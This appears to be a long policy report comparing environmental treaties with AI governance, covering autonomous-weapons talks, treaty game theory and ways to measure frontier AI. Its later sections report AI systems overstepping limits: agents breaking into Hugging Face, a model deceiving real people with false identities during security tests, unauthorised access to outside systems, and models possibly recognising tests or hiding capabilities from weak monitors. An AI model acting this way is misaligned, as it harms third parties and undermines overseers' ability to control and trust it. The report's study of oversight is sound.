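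The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that the 128 parties had agreed on a definition and some basic principles. In August, the UN and the Red Cross had jointly appealed for binding rules, calling the November review conference "the clearest path available" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

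Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a mandate to complete a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. Seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) also reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that, on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

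The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its planned end on Friday the 20th. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the proposal weakened overnight:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| October draft | Negotiate a protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
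| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but other accounts agree on the result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued existing humanitarian law was enough. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names Israel as another opponent.

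In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is reasonable, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But after thirteen years the parties have still not agreed to negotiate any binding rules.

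More measurement would probably not have changed this. The talks produced working papers and definitions, but no shared count of autonomous weapons or of how often armies use them. Such a count would be difficult because a drone that waits for a human's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Better data might help a future treaty, but in November the obstacle was that two major military powers, Russia and the United States, did not want to be bound, and the consensus rule let either of them block negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out of it.

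Those 98 states could negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold suggests they should. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s. When the CCW's members agreed only to tighten the rules on mines, Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty, and 122 signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Most members destroyed their stockpiles, but five countries on or near Russia's border, including Finland and Poland, have withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

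## What the environmental and weapons regimes share and where they differ

The Mediterranean and weapons conventions came with bans from the start. The climate convention took more than five years to produce a limit, and the biodiversity convention has never set a limit on habitat loss. The table counts months from each convention's adoption, and its entries on producers and costs are approximate.

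| | Air pollution (1979) | Ozone (1985) | Climate (1992) | Mediterranean (1976) | Biodiversity (1992) | Weapons (1980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Emissions and deposition of sulphur and nitrogen | Ozone and CFCs in the air; later CFC production | Greenhouse gas emissions | Metals, oil and bacteria in the sea | No common unit | None |
| Who measured it | EMEP and governments | National research programmes; later also governments | Governments, with foreign reviewers | More than 80 laboratories | Governments | Nobody |
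| Months to first binding limit | 68 | 30 | 67 | 0 | No limit | 0 |
| Months until that limit entered into force | 94 | 45 | 153 | 24 | No limit | 38 |
| Main producers | Thousands of power stations and factories | About 15 CFC makers | Nearly every business and household | Hundreds of coastal towns, and many factories | Millions of land users | A few arms-making states |
| Cost of substitutes | Moderate | Low | High in the 1990s, lower now | Low for dumping, high for sewage | High where people need the land | Low for blinding lasers, disputed for autonomous weapons |
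| Penalty for staying out | None | Trade ban | None | None | None | None |
| Result | Sulphur emissions down by 80% or more; treaty's share disputed | 99.5% of controlled substances phased out | Limits lapsed; world emissions still far above the agreed goals | More sewage treatment; no clear trend for the sea | None of the 2020 targets fully met | Blinding lasers hardly used; no agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons |

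The first Mediterranean limit was the ban on dumping, and the first weapons limit was the ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

### Testing the claim that measurement causes limits

Governments adopted both of those bans with little or no shared measurement, so a limit does not always need it. Both bans were easy to accept because dumping caused little of the Mediterranean's pollution and few armies relied on weapons with undetectable fragments.

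Measurement alone is not enough either. Industrial countries have compiled greenhouse gas inventories for three decades, but their binding limits have lapsed. Brazil's satellite maps of forest clearing have not led to a treaty limit on deforestation.

The time gaps are weak evidence of how monitoring affects binding limits. The air pollution and climate regimes took almost the same time to adopt their first limits, 68 and 67 months, although EMEP gave the air pollution regime a much better independent check on governments' figures. The sulphur limit then took another 26 months to enter into force, and Kyoto's limits took another 86. At that stage governments needed domestic approval, and the US Senate's objections had nothing to do with poor data.

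The gaps also depend on where the count begins. Scientists had sampled European rain for 38 years before the Helsinki Protocol, Antarctic ozone for 30 years before Montreal, and carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa for 39 years before Kyoto. The existence of measurements alone therefore cannot explain why governments acted when they did, though particular measurements may still have made particular limits easier to agree on.

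### Four jobs that measurement did

Measurement has served at least four purposes in these regimes: to show harm, assign responsibility, make it possible to define a limit, and detect violations. Some of these uses did more than others to bring about limits.

The ozone regime provides the best evidence that showing harm can lead to limits. DuPont and several European governments changed position soon after scientists reported their findings in 1988. West Germany reversed its position on sulphur after research on its own forests. Neither decisive finding came from a monitoring programme that the relevant convention had created. The experts who met about blinding lasers also made a case for a limit, but they had no monitoring data and relied on medical knowledge of eye injuries.

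EMEP was best at assigning responsibility. Its tables weakened Britain's denials, but Britain did not join a sulphur protocol until 1994. Tracing pollution from one country to another matters less for climate change. Tracing CFC-11 emissions to eastern China helped governments enforce a limit they had already agreed to.

The role of shared monitoring with the widest support is that it helps governments define a limit. The Oslo sulphur cuts and Kyoto's percentage targets both depended on shared figures, while biodiversity still has no comparable unit. But outright bans need no baseline, and governments sometimes start measuring because they have already decided on a limit, as they did with CFC production.

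Efforts to detect violations have mostly come after governments agreed to limits. Air sampling exposed illegal CFC-11, and Kyoto's reviewers found faults in Greece's emissions accounts. In theory, good detection could also persuade a government to accept a limit if it mainly feared that others would cheat. Western governments had that fear about the Soviet bloc in 1979. They accepted the Helsinki target six years later, though EMEP still could not verify a country's yearly emissions. None of the six regimes offers a clear example of better detection persuading a government to accept a limit it had refused.

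### Barrett on trade measures and payments

Scott Barrett's explanation starts from free riding, since a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must do three things at once: attract nearly every country, make members comply and require large cuts. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. The 1992 climate convention, for example, has almost universal membership and very good compliance, but it requires no country to cut emissions.

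Suppose ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 billion euros and brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 billion. If all ten cut, each gains 10 billion and pays 5 billion, so each ends up 5 billion ahead. But a country gets back only 1 billion of the 5 billion it spends, so it is 4 billion better off not cutting, whatever the others do. If every country reasons this way, none cuts.

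Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship costs both sides 1 billion. If k of the other nine countries have joined, the tenth faces this choice:

payoff from joining = (k + 1) − 5 − (9 − k) = 2k − 13

payoff from staying out = k − k = 0

| Other members | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
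| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

With the ban, joining becomes the better choice once seven others have joined. Economists call this a coordination game, because each country wants to do what most of the others do. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a shared problem produces a coordination game at best. The treaty could still end up with no members, since no country wants to join first. A treaty can reduce that risk by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it, as the Montreal Protocol did. As its membership grew, the market open to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

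Payments can bring in countries whose costs are too high for the threat of a trade ban to work. Suppose the tenth country would have to spend 12 billion instead of 5. Even with the other nine as members and a ban in place, joining would leave it 2 billion worse off. But each of the nine would gain 2 billion if the tenth joined, half from cleaner air and half from restored trade. If together they paid it 3 billion, all ten would benefit. China and India held out in much the same way until the other parties created the Multilateral Fund.

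A penalty also has to be one that members would want to carry out. In Barrett's view, the CFC trade ban met this condition because it kept factories from moving to countries outside the protocol. Kyoto's main penalty, extra cuts in the next period, did not. A country that owed those cuts could avoid any loss by holding out for a limit that was looser by the same amount. Other members might also hesitate to suspend a large seller of emission units, since that would raise the price for buyers.

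Barrett admitted that the starting conditions for ozone were "unusually favourable", and doubted that a general trade ban would work for climate change, because making identical products can produce very different emissions and a severe threat might start a trade war. Barrett recommended separate agreements for particular gases and industries, and suggested that a treaty like Montreal would have controlled HFCs better than Kyoto did. Eight years later, governments took roughly this approach to HFCs by adopting the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Barrett (2022) still favours an industry-by-industry approach, with common technology standards.

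The sulphur protocols are harder for Barrett to explain. They included no trade ban and no payments for cutting emissions, yet all parties to the Helsinki Protocol met their target.

### Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on shallow commitments

One explanation for that record is that the target required very little. In the early 1990s, scholars including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaty promises without the threat of punishment. On this view, most violations come from vague wording or a lack of means, so better information and technical help are more effective than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but draw a different conclusion.

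Governments choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Good compliance may therefore mean only that the promises were easy to keep. *From Shared Monitoring to Binding Limits* compares this to a school board member who hears about as few mistakes at concerts in her own district, which cut its music budget, as in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

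Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The Soviet Union, for example, could comply with the Helsinki Protocol just by carrying out its existing plans. Kyoto had similarly undemanding targets. Russia's allowed its emissions to return to their 1990 level, when by 1997 they had already fallen about 30 per cent below it.

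Deeper treaties need stronger punishments for cheating. In one calculation, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them, and either can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs again. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two rounds. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is not specific to trade.

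This argument also implies limits to what monitoring can achieve. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the main powers capped the size of warships, but several of them built ships above their declared weight. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, responded weakly to some of those it knew about. Better monitoring would have helped it detect more violations, but not respond more firmly to those it already knew about.

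Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as shallow too, since companies and governments had made most of the cuts before it was ratified. This is a fair objection to using the 1987 text as proof of deep cooperation, although some of the early cuts may have been made in anticipation of the treaty. The objection applies less well to the later phase-outs. The protocol became much more demanding after 1990, when the parties also extended the trade ban and created the fund. This timing fits the theory's prediction that deeper limits need stronger incentives.

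### Sunstein on national costs and benefits

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives less weight to treaty design. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States largely determined both outcomes, and that it acted on what it expected to gain or lose. The main estimates available at the time, in billions of dollars, were:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, for the United States | 3,575 | 21 |
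| Montreal, for the United States acting alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, for the United States | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto, for the United States acting alone | 0 | 325 |
| Montreal, for the world | about 1,130 | 235 |
| Kyoto, for the world | 96 | 217 to 338 |

On these figures, the United States stood to benefit from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. It had no reason to cheat, so Montreal did not have to solve the free-riding problem in Barrett's example. Kyoto would have cost the United States 27 times what it would have gained, partly because the protocol would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, according to a projection by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Sunstein's account also explains why Europe and the United States swapped roles. European governments resisted CFC limits while their chemical companies were exporting heavily, and later accepted climate targets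 that some of them were already close to meeting.

The table shows Montreal's benefits for the United States as three times its benefits for the whole world because the figures come from different studies. The American study counted deaths from skin cancer until 2165, while the world estimate stopped at 2060. Sunstein acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain and claims only that officials and senators had a rough sense of the numbers. There is some direct evidence of this for ozone, because a cost-benefit study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration.

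Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that the comparison understates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much more governments would have to do about it. These differences make ozone a poor guide to climate, but they are also another reason the costs looked so different. Sunstein predicted that most European Union members would probably miss their Kyoto targets, but every country that stayed in the protocol complied, at least on paper.

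### Did measurement change what governments wanted?

Barrett and Sunstein both explain treaties through national interests, but governments need information to know what their interests are. Nobody could have estimated the benefits of banning CFCs without knowing how much ozone they destroy. If measurement changes those estimates, it may help shape those interests.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, expect a country to push for strict rules when it is vulnerable to environmental damage and can cut emissions cheaply, and to resist when neither is true. Their method predicted most countries' positions on ozone, but on sulphur it worked well only for the countries that pushed hardest. When Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into three groups on climate policy, 11 behaved as predicted, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta add that a government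 acts on the vulnerability it perceives, which can change even when the environment does not.

West Germany is the best example of such a change. Its government reversed its policy once it believed the country's forests were in danger. Researchers later had trouble confirming the cause, which suggests alarming findings can lead a government to act whether or not later research confirms them.

If governments respond to measurements, reassuring results should weaken their support for limits, and in the ozone negotiations they did for a while. Estimates of future ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, and in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned CFC spray cans in 1978 had they known what they had since learned. Support recovered after the 1986 assessment and grew again in 1988. Science does not explain the whole European reversal, because commercial interests also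 changed. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's main CFC producer, had opposed controls but came to see a market in substitutes.

Climate change fits the argument badly. Evidence of harm has grown stronger for decades, but it has not brought the largest emitters back to binding international limits, partly because of who suffers the damage and when. Small island states see the danger clearly but have few emissions to cut. Early studies suggested that the United States would suffer less than most countries and that its farmers might even gain. Later estimates of climate damage were much higher, but American policy has changed more with the president than with the evidence.

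### Conditions for moving from measurement to limits

The cases suggest that measurement is most likely to help when it reveals serious harm to countries that can do something about it. It also needs to produce a quantity that negotiators can write into a treaty, unless they want an outright ban. Substitutes have to be affordable, or somebody has to pay for them. Mild limits can work without penalties, as with sulphur in the 1980s, but a limit that most governments would otherwise exceed probably needs trade measures or payments. All of this is easier when there are few producers, because governments can count their output and negotiate with them directly.

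Six cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six regimes can cover at most six of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages of the ozone problem, including a danger that was easy to explain, scientific agreement, available substitutes and benefits that exceeded the costs. The Montreal Protocol added a trade ban and a fund, so almost any of these conditions could explain its success.

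The six regimes are not independent, because many of the same governments negotiated them and UNEP helped to set up several. Researchers also judge costs and interests after they know the outcome, so they may infer low costs from the fact that governments accepted a treaty. A treaty with a trade ban but no affordable substitutes would help to separate Barrett's explanation from Sunstein's, but none of the six regimes has that combination.

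## What governments and scientists now measure about AI

In the pollution treaties, shared measurement helped most when it gave negotiators a quantity to limit. Governments have not agreed on such a quantity for AI. Several bodies collect evidence about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, but most of these bodies depend on what companies choose to share.

| Body | What it produces | What it can require from AI companies |
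|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yearly assessments and shorter briefs | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews of existing research | Nothing |
| Network of government AI institutes | Shared testing methods | Nothing |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | Nothing |
| European Commission | Enforcement of EU law | Documents, access to models, and changes to them |

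### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel reports only on non-military uses of AI and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, voted against.

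The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for anyone who hopes to measure first and set limits later. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but they may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

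In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the incident combined three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

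The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and separate from it, although the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than a hundred experts contribute, and its advisory panel includes nominees from about thirty countries. The first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

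Both projects could give governments a common starting point, as the 1986 ozone assessment did. But neither group of AI experts can make a company open its records, whereas ozone scientists could measure CFCs in the air themselves.

### Government institutes, the OECD and the European Union

In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models, and other countries followed. An international network formed in November 2024 with ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China. In joint exercises, several of the members' institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared results, much as EMEP's coordinating centre sends identical samples to national laboratories. The British and American institutes test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

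In 2023 the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used a questionnaire to ask companies how they follow it. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Most answers describe policies, so nobody can add them up or compare them with a target.

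The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, companies must keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers allow genuine verification, but mostly for models offered in Europe. It is less clear how far they apply to a model that an American company uses only internally. The Commission must also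 protect trade secrets, so much of what it learns will not be shared.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started with a narrower proposal. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out US export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said this round included the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

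Both governments announced an agreement later that week, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. In two or three sentences, each commits the governments to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

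Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the 1979 air pollution convention, though vague about cutting emissions, listed the data governments were to exchange.

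The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"), by 玉渊谭天, cites people involved on the Chinese side and sets out what the talks would have to settle. The two governments would first need a common definition of a major risk. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do about a country that failed to report. The commentary also argues for measuring first, because without notifications there is no record of cases, and without a record nobody can learn how the risks develop or control them.

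It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent announced a different result. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).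 An opinion article published on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still describes the next session as scheduled for that month.

Even if the channel works as planned, it will carry only what each government chooses to report, and the public texts include no way for either to verify the other's reports.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the only one of this section's four candidate quantities that the EU has written into law as a numerical threshold for frontier models.

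A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the computer works out how to correct it. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

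6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is almost four times the EU threshold. A second estimate can be made from the hardware. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they performed about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 per cent more than the first estimate. Both sets of figures came from Meta, but an inspector could compare the chip-hours with a data centre's own logs or its electricity use.

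The formula gives very different answers if the wrong parameters go into it. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time:

| DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all parameters | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
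| Counting those in use | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The second figure is correct. An outsider who knew only the model's total size would place it well above the EU threshold, but the model was at about a third of that threshold.

The calculation also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now use a lot of computation in a later stage, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Suppose a model of Llama's size writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers and then trains on all of them. Writing takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, which adds 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An estimate based on the original text alone would leave out nearly half the total.

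European guidelines tell companies to include such later training and the computing used to produce artificial training data. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent or more that Di Primio found in national sulphur estimates.

A limit on training compute would be easy to write, since it needs only a number and a counting rule, but a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models over time. In 2024 researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed under the limit could build after two years what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. A model can also perform better when it spends longer on each answer, which uses no additional training compute.

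### Stocks of advanced chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to CFCs, because few companies make them and they are physical goods that cross borders. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Both companies know how many chips they ship, cloud companies know how many they run, and customs agencies and export licences provide partial records.

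Negotiators could calculate each country's yearly supply of chips with the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula, weighting each type of chip by its speed. Since chips accumulate, they would then need to add up the yearly supplies and subtract the chips that owners had retired.

Outsiders can check part of this. A chip of the kind Meta used draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Analysts can find data centres that large in satellite images and estimate their power supply from the cooling equipment and electrical connections. Chips spread among many ordinary data centres are much harder to find.

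Counting chips shows the most their owner could train, but not how the chips are being used. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 such chips could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in eleven days. The same chips could instead be used all year to answer customers' questions.

The country where chips are located can also mislead, because Chinese companies have rented computing power in foreign data centres. The United States tightened its rules on this in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that Bessent also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that American licences allow, because it is trying to build its own supply. If that supply grows, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

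### Results of capability tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or carrying out research without help. These abilities are closer to what worries governments than compute and chips, which are inputs. Developers hold most of the test results. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but testing one before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's cooperation.

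In a June 2026 evaluation, the American group METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. METR had chosen the tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one and concluded that it needed harder tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

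A low score can mislead as well. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Governments could write a limit such as "no company may release a model that passes this test without these safeguards". But they would have to fix the test, the tools and the amount of effort in advance, and developers could then train models for the test or stop just short of the limit. Tests also become too easy within months, while amending a treaty can take years. Anthropic's August report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can revise its own thresholds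 quickly because nobody else has to agree.

### Serious incidents

An incident is evidence that something has gone wrong in practice, not just in a laboratory's calculations. The developer usually has the most complete record, in transcripts of what the model did, but victims and outside testers may have part of it.

On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its security tests that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access to solve a hacking puzzle in a simulated network. The model created false identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

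The number of similar cases Anthropic found depended on which transcripts it searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of the company's models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a group of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August only while collecting material to share with METR. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and one of Anthropic's own models reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

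A cap on incidents would therefore punish the companies that looked hardest for them. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches thoroughly and finds eight, and the other barely looks and finds two. Only the first would break a cap of five.

A duty to report known incidents within a deadline would avoid some of this problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An inspector could compare a report's date with the company's internal messages. Proving that a company should have found an incident it missed would be harder, unless the rule also specified which records to keep and how to search them.

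### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers might fill some of these gaps, but the best-documented attempts show how much their work depends on the access they get. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

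In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training that had given the models acceptable goals. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

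The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. They saw examples, which Anthropic had withheld from the public version, suggesting that its internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A government that read only the published report would have had too favourable a picture of that monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were checking the company's account without independent measurements. Foreign experts usually review greenhouse gas inventories in a similar way, from documents. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process, but a developer with more to hide might have used those rights.

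Outside review has still had some effect. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot study, examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all agreed to take part.

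Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data for a second review, published in November. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk was low but think it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If a treaty limit used similar wording, its parties could have the same data and still disagree about whether someone had broken it.

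### What outsiders can measure without permission

In October, METR's reviewers could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not all the evidence behind it. EMEP's modellers had a similar problem, because they relied on Soviet figures they could not fully check. But EMEP could also sample sulphur after it crossed a border, as South Korea and Japan later did with CFC-11 from China.

Outsiders can also gather some evidence about AI by testing public models, photographing large data centres from space and investigating attacks on their own computers. Governments could pool these findings without waiting for a treaty. But a company can train a model, test it and use it for its own research without producing anything that another country could sample. Researchers may notice an unusually large data centre without knowing that a model like Anthropic's Model 2 exists.

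Sulphur emissions also had a common unit, the tonne, so negotiators could add those from a Polish power station to those from a British refinery and work out where both were likely to land. Chip counts, test scores and a break-in at Hugging Face have no common unit, and researchers have no formula that reliably converts any of them into an amount of harm.

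## The Council of Europe AI convention and proposals for a UN one

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is more useful to someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm than to a government worried about losing control of a model. It does not require anyone to count computing power, chips or serious incidents.

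### Duties and exemptions in the 2024 convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights. If a welfare office decides claims with an AI system that could significantly affect people's rights, the government must ensure that officials document the system and that rejected applicants receive enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority.

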